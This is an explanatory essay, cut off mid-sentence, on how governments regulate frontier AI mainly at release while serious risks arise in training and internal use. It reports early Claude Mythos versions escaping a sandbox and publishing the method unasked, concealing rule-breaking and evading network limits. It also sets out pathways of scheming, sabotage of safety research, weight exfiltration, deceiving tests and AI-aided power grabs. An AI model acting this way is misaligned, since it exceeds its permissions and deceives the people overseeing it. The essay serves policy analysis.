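# How government reactions to frontier AI can push toward non-deployment and miss the largest risks

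## The argument and the terms it uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments trying to prevent serious harm from such models have mostly aimed their rules at release, when a company makes a model available to customers or the public. Some AI safety researchers and policy analysts think this misses a large part of the danger. They argue that an alarmed government tends to hold back a finished model or act on harms that people can already see, while the risks that worry them most arise earlier, when a company is still training the model or using it internally. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, a July article for the legal publication Lawfare, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warned that "a deployment-focused approach fails to address some of the most serious future risks", since those might come from models that companies use internally.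 A stronger version of the argument is that keeping a model from the public can itself increase the danger.

Others dispute these researchers' ranking of risks, which puts loss of control near the top. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

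The harms that people can already see have a much longer record. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a public database that has collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses since November 2020. This record of actual events is a serious reason to give those harms priority. But the count cannot rank them against catastrophic risks, because the database tracks harm from deployed systems and would not in any case include a catastrophe that has not occurred.

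### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's early history in unusual detail. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

| Stage | Dates for Mythos | Who can see the model | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
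| Training | Before and after 24 February 2026 | The company's staff | Theft of the weights; misbehaviour during training |
| Internal use | From 24 February | The company's staff | Theft; misuse by employees; AI agents acting against the company's wishes on its own systems |
| Outside testing and limited access | Announced 7 April | Staff, chosen testers (some of them government bodies) and partner organisations | All of the above, plus accidents or misuse at the partners |
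| Public release | 9 June, as Fable 5 | Everyone | All of the above, plus harm to and by the public |

The stages overlap. Anthropic was still training Mythos when its staff started using early versions, and it adjusted the training several times because of what they saw.

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It did this to download data that would let it shortcut its task. Researchers worry about such behaviour because it may be a sign of misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a simple example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

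Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also releases it. The word "deployment" alone causes confusion because it can also mean release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, uses "deployment decisions" in that sense. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) described how internal use differs from what customers get. Staff often work with versions that lack the public product's safeguards, and the model may be able to edit company code or start training runs.

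A company needs those permissions for automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building the next AI systems. A model does part of this work when it designs an experiment, writes the code and analyses the results. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has set March 2028 as the goal for "a true automated AI researcher". In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos was not yet speeding up research enough to compress two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

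Before opening Mythos to its staff, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen quick checks, which it had never done before. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and general internal use began on 24 February. A few dozen significant incidents followed, and the checks had caught none of the most worrying behaviour. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a restricted computer. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Other early versions concealed rule-breaking, or shut down other researchers' test runs despite a warning to be careful.

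Anthropic has not seen the same severe misbehaviour in the model's final version, and it is fairly confident that the incidents were reckless shortcuts on tasks people had given the model, with no hidden aim behind them. That makes them a borderline case of misalignment. They fit Bengio and colleagues' definition, which covers any behaviour that conflicts with developers' intentions, but they count less clearly if the term requires an unintended goal.

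On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced Mythos and said that it would not make the model generally available. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. Keeping a finished model from the public, or from all but a few approved users, is called non-deployment. Anthropic chose it in this case, but governments can also impose it, as the US government did in June 2026 when it barred the public release of OpenAI's newest model.

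The public got its version of Mythos, Fable 5, on 9 June, when staff had been using Mythos for fifteen weeks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes Fable 5 as the same base model with added safeguards around its riskiest functions, including cybersecurity and biology.

Downstream harm is harm that occurs when people use a released model. For example, a patient might follow a chatbot's unsafe medical advice, or a fraudster might use a chatbot to write messages that scam someone. The fraud is also misuse, which means deliberately using a model to do harm. Misuse can also happen without a release, for example if an employee used an unreleased model to harm the company's critics.

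Loss of control could likewise begin before or after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals, from a passive one, in which people gradually cede control. In the active form, a research agent might copy its weights to outside servers and keep running there after its developer tries to shut it down. A government might lose control passively by handing so many decisions to AI that it could no longer take them back. Most of the argument about release concerns the active form.

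### Four premises

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Governments see released products best.
2. Stopping a release is the easiest lever for them to pull.
3. The risks that safety researchers rank highest can arise before release.
4. Withholding a model has costs of its own for safety.

Governments can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and outside research. Internal use produces none of these, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to tell them, as Kwon and Casper point out. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that policymakers debate chatbots and deepfakes while the most capable models remain hidden inside companies. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the likely result "governance by streetlight," in which officials focus on what they happen to learn about and leave unregulated whatever developers manage to conceal.

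There is some evidence that officials have a sound picture of unreleased models, which would count against the claim about visibility. Government bodies tested Mythos before any public version existed. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on the risks of internal use. If those reports prove accurate and officials act on them, the claim will look dated, but it is too early to say so. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what specific information companies should give.

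A release is a single event that a government can forbid, and a threat may be enough to stop it. Tech Policy Press favours federal review before release, including for models whose weights anyone can download. It nevertheless describes the American review scheme as "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that a crackdown may be the only option for a government with no other tools ready.

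The natural objection is that governments have a better tool than stopping releases. Just Security argues for regulating computing power, because frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, only a handful of firms make them, and governments can control that supply chain. There is also a precedent for putting inspectors inside companies, since the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities. This premise would be wrong if governments limited chips for training, or put inspectors in AI companies, about as readily as they stop releases.

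**Harm before release.** In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes three ways a model can cause harm before release. Outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and AI agents may pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights off company hardware. METR points out that a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. The Mythos incidents are a mild example. A careful check missed behaviour that appeared within weeks of ordinary use, though monitoring caught it before it caused a disaster.

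A long run of such catches, with increasingly capable models and no serious problems missed, would be good evidence against the premise. So would a finding that severe harm requires the wide access that only release provides. Some severe harm clearly does depend on outside users. METR acknowledges that testing before release can prevent many harms, including the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, which safety researchers also rank as a high danger. The claim can therefore apply only to some of the largest risks.

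The internal-public gap is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of the best one the public can use. It grows when a company holds back a finished model and keeps working. Eli Lifland argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) that a larger gap gives society less warning of what is coming and concentrates power in fewer hands. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that by default a few dozen insiders would be responsible for working out whether the most advanced systems were trustworthy, when thousands of outside researchers could be studying them. He had earlier believed that openness was the danger because it would feed a race, but he changed his mind after concluding that the race was happening anyway.

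Early evidence from Mythos partly weakens the case against withholding models. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, software defenders such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used their private access to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. If limited access generally brings most of the benefits of release, withholding a model sacrifices little. Withholding might even be better than release if releases mainly help rival developers automate their own research, which Lifland thinks is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models.

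### A weak conclusion and a strong one

If serious harm can arise before release, rules that apply only at release are not enough. This weak conclusion needs no other premise. Governments might still stop at release rules because of what they can see and which measures they find easy to use. METR holds the weak conclusion while calling testing before release "likely a necessary measure". A government that agrees can keep all its release rules and add earlier tests, better protection for model weights and closer monitoring of internal use.

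The strong conclusion is that restricting release makes things worse. Lifland defends a tentative version, that release should not be delayed unless development and internal use slow down too. His argument concerns automated AI research, in which a company uses a model internally to build its successor. If that model is misaligned, it can shape the successor's aims. This happens before anyone decides whether to release the successor, which may by then be good enough at appearing safe to pass the tests. Keeping each model from the public in the meantime does not interrupt this process, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice the problem.

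The strong conclusion holds only if withholding does more harm than good, which is much harder to establish. Lifland thinks delay reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect in the medium term and probably does harm in the long term. He says he is far from confident that policies that delay release are harmful on balance. Someone who puts most weight on the next few months could accept his whole account and still favour delay.

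The strength of Lifland's case also depends on what a restriction affects. He notes that the export controls on Fable 5 may have held up Anthropic's internal use as well, and that delaying release could turn out to be a step towards slowing work inside companies. His case is strongest against restrictions that slow the release of models but leave companies free to train new ones as fast as before. The commentator Andrew Curran saw Washington's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this way, in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

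## 2023 to 2024: governments turn to product release and visible harms

A drug company knows far more about a new medicine than the patients who will take it, and the patients bear the risk. Governments therefore make the company test the medicine and satisfy a regulator before selling it. Carmakers crash-test their designs before sale for much the same reason, and in the United States a new aircraft needs government approval before it enters service. A check at the point of sale works well if the product does little harm before then, as with pills stored in a warehouse. Officials can also easily see a sale and forbid it.

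The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a search for ways to regulate AI, and product safety regulation was an obvious precedent. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how it might apply to frontier models. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper considered requiring developers to get a licence before widely releasing a frontier model, and compared this to the rule that a drug can go on sale only after proper testing. To get the licence, a developer would have to meet safety standards, and the paper suggested four to begin with: assess the model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, base the decision about release on the results, and keep watching for new problems afterwards. The paper cited an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported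 advance approval for certain AI systems, and a later survey that put support at 70%.

Anderljung and colleagues also recognized limits to the comparison. A model can be stolen or used internally before release, and a company might never release it widely, using it instead to develop other things to sell. They concluded that a licence for release alone might be inadequate, and that a licence for development might be a useful addition. It could require strong security and a risk assessment before each new training run. Such rules are less common, but an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens in the United States have to register and accept inspections, whether or not they mean to sell anything.

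The objection that a check at release comes too late had already appeared in 2023, two years before METR and others pressed it, but the 2023 proposal still put release first. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in an article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, again called for licences for deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. One reason for caution in the 2023 paper was that early rules might entrench a poor understanding of the technology or burden safety research.

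Models also differ from drugs in what people discover after release. GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone found that asking it to think step by step improved its answers. A test before release can hardly measure an ability that nobody yet knows how to draw out.

The early agreements between companies and governments were voluntary. Seven companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to give NIST, the US standards agency, access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. The agreements also timed access relative to public release, so it is hard to say when testers would see a model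 that a company did not release.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments, including the US and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. British regulation changed little. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a policy of governing AI where people use it, through existing regulators. The government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor the larger risks but did not regulate the development of frontier models.

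### An order that reached training

President Biden went further. He signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same week as Bletchley, and its reporting rules did not wait for a release. Section 4.2, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing a large enough model or showed an intent to develop one. The reports had to cover:

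- any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any results they had from tests for specific dangers, such as a model helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or copying itself.

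The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than anyone had used so far. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in about twelve days. The government would therefore learn who had the hardware to train a model covered by the order, as well as who was planning to.

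The order required a company to report even if it never meant to release its model, which is good evidence that alarmed governments can pay attention to more than release. But it gave officials information without much power to act on it. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do. The president had emergency powers and some agencies had powers that might apply, but none of these had been designed for that situation.

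Commerce sent selected companies a single survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that a company planning a large training run in the next six months would have had to notify Commerce every quarter. Commerce would then have sent the company questions, which could go beyond the topics in the rule. The company would have had 30 days to answer and 7 days for any follow-up, and could have faced civil or criminal penalties for refusing.

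Critics objected mainly to the legal basis. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, and earlier governments had mostly used its powers to collect information for one-off surveys of an industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that an emergency law should not be used for peacetime purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock thought the rule was lawful. The leading AI companies that commented did not oppose reporting in principle, though Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times and OpenAI wanted the questions limited to national security. Bullock expected the requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

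President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Biden administration had never finalized the reporting rule, and according to ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, a general freeze on new regulations then halted it. Congress had passed no law to keep the reports coming. Trump's own order on frontier models, in June 2026, was narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies may volunteer a new model for a 30-day government review before they give it to other trusted partners, and the review focuses on hacking ability.

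### Nine forums in the Senate

Congress moved more slowly. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised private forums where senators could hear from outside experts. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and three colleagues, held nine that autumn with more than 150 experts. The forums' official topics fall roughly into four groups.

| Main subject | Forums |
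|---|---|
| General opening | 1. Inaugural forum |
| Innovation and national strength | 2. Supporting US innovation; 9. National security |
| Harms already visible or expected soon | 3. Workforce; 4. High-impact uses; 5. Elections and democracy; 6. Privacy and liability; 7. Transparency, intellectual property and copyright |
| Extreme risk | 8. Safeguarding against AI risks |

By this count, five forums covered present or near-term harms and one covered extreme risk. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, Zvi Mowshowitz instead counts three forums on everyday harms, three on benefits, and at most part of the last two on existential risk. The count of five is debatable because several forums mixed harms with benefits, but extreme risk gets a small share under either count.

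Even the eighth forum did not spend all its time on the risks. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside one hour for long-term risks and another for possible solutions. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Schumer began by asking each of the seventeen participants to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with extreme AI risk, gave a double-digit figure. Others said zero, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell noticed that nearly everyone who did so had a financial interest in AI. Bourgon still found it encouraging that senators were asking.

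The ninth forum, on national security, took place the same day. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) chose innovation and competition with the Chinese government as the forum's first subject.

In May 2024 the working group published a roadmap for legislation. Its introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios". The roadmap's concrete requests to Senate committees included laws against AI-generated sexual images of children and other harmful deepfakes, protection for children online, and ways to deter fraud against elderly people and veterans. The group also wanted at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI innovation.

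### Why visible harms draw action

The seventh forum illustrates how a visible harm becomes a bill. An actor whose voice or face is used in a recording without permission can find out and tell a senator. Actors also have a union, SAG-AFTRA, which had just won substantial control over digital copies of its members after a long Hollywood strike. Its chief negotiator asked the forum for a federal right to one's own voice and likeness. A group of senators had already drafted a bill, the NO FAKES Act, and the Motion Picture Association wanted stronger free-speech protections in it, so organised groups on both sides had a text to bargain over. People who might die in a future disaster do not know who they are, so they have no comparable group to lobby for them.

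Evidence of visible harms is also easier to find. A senator can listen to a cloned voice and compare it with the original. At the eighth forum, by contrast, the experts could offer only their own estimates, which ranged from zero to double digits.

Visible harms often fall to an existing agency. The working group started from the view that consumer protection and civil rights law should also apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. In Britain, the regulators for communications, competition, privacy and finance had coordinated on digital matters since 2020. Giving such agencies a new task is much easier than creating one to inspect training runs. A new agency would need experts whom governments do not yet employ and powers that no statute clearly grants.

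Members of the US House of Representatives also face voters every two years. This gives them a reason to prefer a law against deepfakes, which they can present as an achievement, over a law to prevent a catastrophe ten years from now, which costs money immediately and has no visible result if it works. Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators" from the future, but Ritchie and colleagues found that policy action did not immediately follow.

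This explanation is an inference from who attended the forums and what lawmakers asked for. Another explanation is that many lawmakers may have thought the extreme risks unlikely. A House of Lords committee took that view in 2018, when it judged that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Both disbelief and political incentives could have influenced lawmakers, and evidence from the forums does not show how much each contributed. Johnson's speech, if he meant it, is weak evidence for the role of incentives.

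A visible harm also doesn't guarantee a law. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-made, without their consent. But Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Congress also considered banning most state AI laws that year without passing federal ones to replace them.

The states have been more active, largely on the same subjects. Before ChatGPT existed, California already required some bots to identify themselves, and deepfakes were a widespread concern. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring. Kraus's examples of more recent state laws include eighteen in California, a general AI law in Texas, and one in Utah on mental health chatbots. These examples cannot show what share of state laws deals with each subject. States have also legislated on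 frontier safety, through California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Members of Congress have also proposed applying the product-safety approach to harms of this kind. The Congressional Research Service lists the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among bills that would require companies to evaluate certain models before deployment.

### What safety researchers expected

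The best-known demand from people worried about extreme risk came in a March 2023 open letter, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell and Yoshua Bengio were among the leading signatories. The letter had nearly 34,000 signatures by December, but no government imposed the pause.

Many of these people had long assumed that society would ignore the danger until too late. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in late 2023 that events had refuted this. Within a year there had been the executive order, the Bletchley summit, hearings in Congress and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists, all while AI still had very little effect on the economy. Barnett therefore expected rules to become stricter and broader as models grew more powerful and fear of losing control spread. He thought campaigners should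 worry less about whether regulation would come and more about its quality.

Barnett even expected governments to deal with deception, where a model behaves well under test to hide other aims. Another researcher, Oliver Habryka, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt policies such as tests that could withstand a deceptive model. Barnett thought there was a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would have sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He did not think the tests would have to be foolproof, which may explain some of the disagreement.

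Those who replied to Barnett mostly agreed that governments had moved faster than expected, but some doubted that the trend would continue by itself, because people concerned about AI risk had worked hard to bring about the recent action. One respondent called the Bletchley declaration vague and said it barely touched on control. This respondent also feared that a government could pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge loophole for models whose weights anyone can download.

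Barnett's own fear was that governments would act hastily on a mistaken picture of the risks. He gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even where the copying itself was legal. Some critics say the law discouraged research on cryptography.

Events went against Barnett's forecast at first. Kraus found that the G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", although the group had written a detailed code of conduct on AI risks two years earlier. Britain and the United States both dropped the word from the names of their AI safety institutes. Kraus attributes much of this change to the Trump administration, but points out that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, when it had a promising domestic AI company to protect. The American restrictions of June 2026 fit Barnett's forecast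 better, since alarming abilities did lead to forceful action. But he had predicted sensible rules as well as strict ones, and it is harder to claim that these restrictions were sensible.

### The case for starting with present harms

Lawmakers have good reasons besides political convenience to start with present harms. These harms are documented, in CSET's incident records among other places, so lawmakers can check whether a rule addresses a real problem and whether it works. The harms also affect people now. Someone who has lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam has a strong claim on a legislature's time that doesn't depend on a forecast. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst who attended the eighth forum, put the chance of AI doom in the same range as other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. If she is right, lawmakers who spend time on AI doom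 have less time for people with better-established problems.

Many of those problems still have no adequate remedy. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told Miller that security agencies had raced to deploy AI while enforceable safeguards for civil rights had "barely taken shape". If a government cannot protect people from its own AI systems, it may not be ready to supervise the most advanced laboratories.

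The argument about capacity is that officials who enforce rules on present systems learn how models fail, which tests are informative and what companies can reasonably disclose. Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this. They thought governments could start work immediately on safety standards and on learning more about what companies were building, and that both steps could also help with existing systems. Okezue Bell, who leads the group Fidutam, argued at the eighth forum that near-term harms such as discrimination and disinformation might grow into very large ones, in which case work on them would also address extreme risk.

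Safety researchers do not generally dismiss present harms. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems need urgent attention, and that frontier regulation should complement that work. But they disagreed that work on current risks would naturally lead to frontier regulation. They argued that rules for particular sectors would probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed, because a dangerous model can reach criminals and hostile governments outside any regulated sector.

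British experience partly supports them. British regulators had dealt with AI at the point of use for years, but when worries about frontier models grew, the government had to build a separate institute to study them. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier development but had not done so by July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

Waiting for documented harm is also a poor strategy if the first serious case might be impossible to reverse. Russell complained that many participants in the eighth forum denied the risk, while none claimed to know how to control a system more capable than people. He thought only someone with a solution was entitled to be sceptical. That sets a very high burden of proof, and Omaar could reply that the same reasoning would justify alarm about almost any imagined disaster. Russell's argument is more persuasive when precautions require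 little effort. By Bullock's estimate, the reporting rule that lapsed in January 2025 would have required little more from developers than an email or two every few months. Officials would have learned about model training while they still had time to do so.

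## 2025: the case that the largest risks begin before release

On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump revoked the order behind those reports, METR published its essay on the dangers of unreleased models. The essay criticised the focus on testing models before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had built their safety policies around such tests, and outside evaluators, including METR, had also concentrated on them. METR thought this focus would make sense if most of the danger came from customers. But a company can endanger the public even if it only stores a powerful model or uses it privately.

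Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, followed in April with a much longer account, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems and two dangers: a loss of control that begins with automated AI research, and a seizure of power by people with private access to a model. It discusses theft and misuse by employees mostly in footnotes, and METR's essay says more about them. Together, the two works describe five pathways from an unreleased model to serious harm.

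### What differs inside the company

Most of the pathways depend on conditions inside a company that customers never encounter. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. They train the customer version further to refuse some requests. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives staff a reason to work without them. Companies also have weaker commercial reasons to fix an internal model, since public failures can drive customers away but internal ones may never become known.

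Permissions differ too. An agent that helps with AI research may need to read the company's code and unpublished ideas, write new code, and run experiments on very large computing clusters. Each permission makes the agent more useful and its mistakes more damaging. At the extreme, a model could have the power to change its own weights, its successor's training, or the systems that monitor it. In 2025, engineers usually approved code that an AI had written, but Stix and colleagues thought AI might soon write code faster than people could review it.

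Outsiders see none of this. Even staff may discover what a model can do only by using it, and so learn about a fault only after it has caused a failure.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their account of safeguards and permissions was partly speculative, because companies had published so little about internal use. Anthropic's report on Mythos later supported one part of it. A day of checks had missed the most worrying behaviour, which staff found through ordinary work.

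### Theft and misuse by insiders

Theft is the simplest pathway. A company trains a model, an intruder copies the weights, and the intruder or a buyer uses the model to do harm. The danger begins as soon as the weights are worth stealing, which can be months before anyone proposes a release.

METR also argues that training a model is harder to undo than any later decision about it. A company can withdraw a model if customers misuse it, or stop internal use if employees do, but the weights remain on the company's computers. The useful time to check security is therefore before training, when the company can still decide not to build something it cannot protect. METR compares this with the early controls on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology.

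An order that bars a release therefore does not directly prevent theft. It might help indirectly, since METR accepts that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives a company some protection. That protection disappears if the order itself makes the model widely known.

Insiders can also misuse a model before its release, as soon as they have access to it. An employee might, for example, corrupt the training of the next model so that it serves his interests. Pre-release testing does little to prevent this because it measures what outsiders could do with the public version, while the employee may have a version without safeguards.

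Stix and colleagues point to the system prompt, the instructions an operator places ahead of every user's request. Anyone who can change it can change whom the model serves. They cite an episode from early 2025, when the system prompt for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed the report. The abuse, if it was one, was small, and it happened in a public product, where outsiders had a chance of noticing. The same instruction in a private model would have been much harder to discover.

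A company can reduce the risk that a user is a criminal by giving fewer people access, say five instead of a hundred. But if all five are executives, there may be nobody among them who would object to what the others are doing.

### A model that works against its developers

The third pathway begins with a misaligned model. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or the good behaviour a model learns in training might not carry over to real work. Stix and colleagues are most worried about what they call scheming, in which a model pursues unintended goals covertly and strategically.

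They expect scheming partly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long and difficult task is easier with more resources and fewer interruptions. Someone writing a novel needs time, money and quiet, and so does someone starting a company. An AI system with an ambitious task might likewise benefit from more computing power and from not being shut down, whatever the task is, even if nobody built in a desire for power.

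Their example is a model with the broad task of improving AI research:

1. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and its impressed developers give it more resources and independence.
2. It runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal questions and arguments about its objectives.
3. It gets round one of these obstacles, its results improve, and training rewards whatever it did.
4. After many repetitions, gaining resources and avoiding oversight become goals in themselves.
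5. The model uses its position to sabotage safety research, copy itself to computers outside the company, or take control of the company's systems.

A release check would come too late for the third step and those after it, because the model is already in use by then. The check might also fail, since a scheming model has a reason to look harmless or incompetent during testing.

The later steps in this example are much less well supported than the early ones. Anthropic saw Mythos get round network restrictions during training to make its task easier, which resembles the third step. The fourth step requires developers to repeatedly miss such behaviour and keep rewarding it, but Anthropic found and studied at least some of the cases. By April 2025, researchers had seen scheming only in controlled experiments, and only in what Stix and colleagues call incompetent forms. People disagree mainly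 about whether a more capable model would scheme well enough to get through all five steps.

### Research that outruns oversight

In the fourth pathway, AI speeds up AI research until people can no longer supervise it. A company uses its best model to help build a better one, then puts the better model to work on the next. Competition encourages the company to make each switch as soon as it can, which leaves less time to test the new model.

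Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a calculation about algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how much computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples every year, so that a developer can match last year's result with a third of the computing. If AI researchers raised that yearly growth from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9, efficiency would triple in half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3.

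By their own formula, this doubles the rate of progress, although they describe it as tripling, because each calendar year now contains two years of progress at the old rate. If the rate tripled, k would be 27, and a year's progress at the old rate would take four months.

The calculation also holds k at 9, whereas in a feedback loop each new model would raise it again. Stix and colleagues think such a loop could lead to explosive growth. It might not, because experiments take computing time however clever the researcher is, and progress could slow as the easier improvements run out.

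Even a doubling would be a problem for a release check. If the company keeps replacing its internal model while officials examine the last one, they will always be studying an old system. They also might not know that anything unusual was happening. Progress of this kind comes from better software, so it does not require a new data centre that outsiders could see, and a rule that counts computing operations, as Biden's order did, might not detect it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly concludes that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

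### Power without a release

The last pathway can occur even if the model behaves as intended. If automated research gives one company a model far better than anything its rivals have, the few people who control it could use it to outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any industry, or to acquire capabilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons.

In the worst case, a small group could use AI systems against an elected government. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. Stix and colleagues fear that a small group could use AI systems to do that work instead, especially if the armed forces had come to depend on those systems. A government might also hand over power without any plot, by coming to depend on one company's model.

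A release check would come too late here, if it came at all, because the company doesn't need to sell the model to anyone. The model is so valuable to the few people who have it because it hasn't been released.

Stix and colleagues also argue that companies may choose this course for ordinary business reasons. AI researchers are among a company's scarcest and most expensive workers. A model that could do the work of tens of millions of them might be worth far more in the company's own laboratory than on sale. Releasing it would also let rivals use it in their own research. In a race that the first company to arrive might win outright, it could make sense to stop selling or discussing the best model.

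Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was thin. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also kept Voice Engine, which imitates voices, internal for over a year, but they attributed this to caution and praised it. A better example is Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated plan is to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. It would presumably keep every earlier model to itself.

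The prediction has not clearly come true. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for fifteen weeks before the public got a version of it, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4 internal for longer, and Anthropic held Mythos back because of the danger of hacking. Companies also need sales to pay for their computers, which gives them a reason to release models. But Stix and colleagues were writing about models that could replace most of a company's researchers, and their argument grows stronger as models approach that ability.

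### How much research AI already does

In early 2025, automated AI research was largely a forecast. The evidence is now much better, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which has published more than its competitors.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic still based its judgement about this risk mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic also compared how Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

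In September the company published an index of its own automation in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude had led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The method, as set out in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, had three stages:

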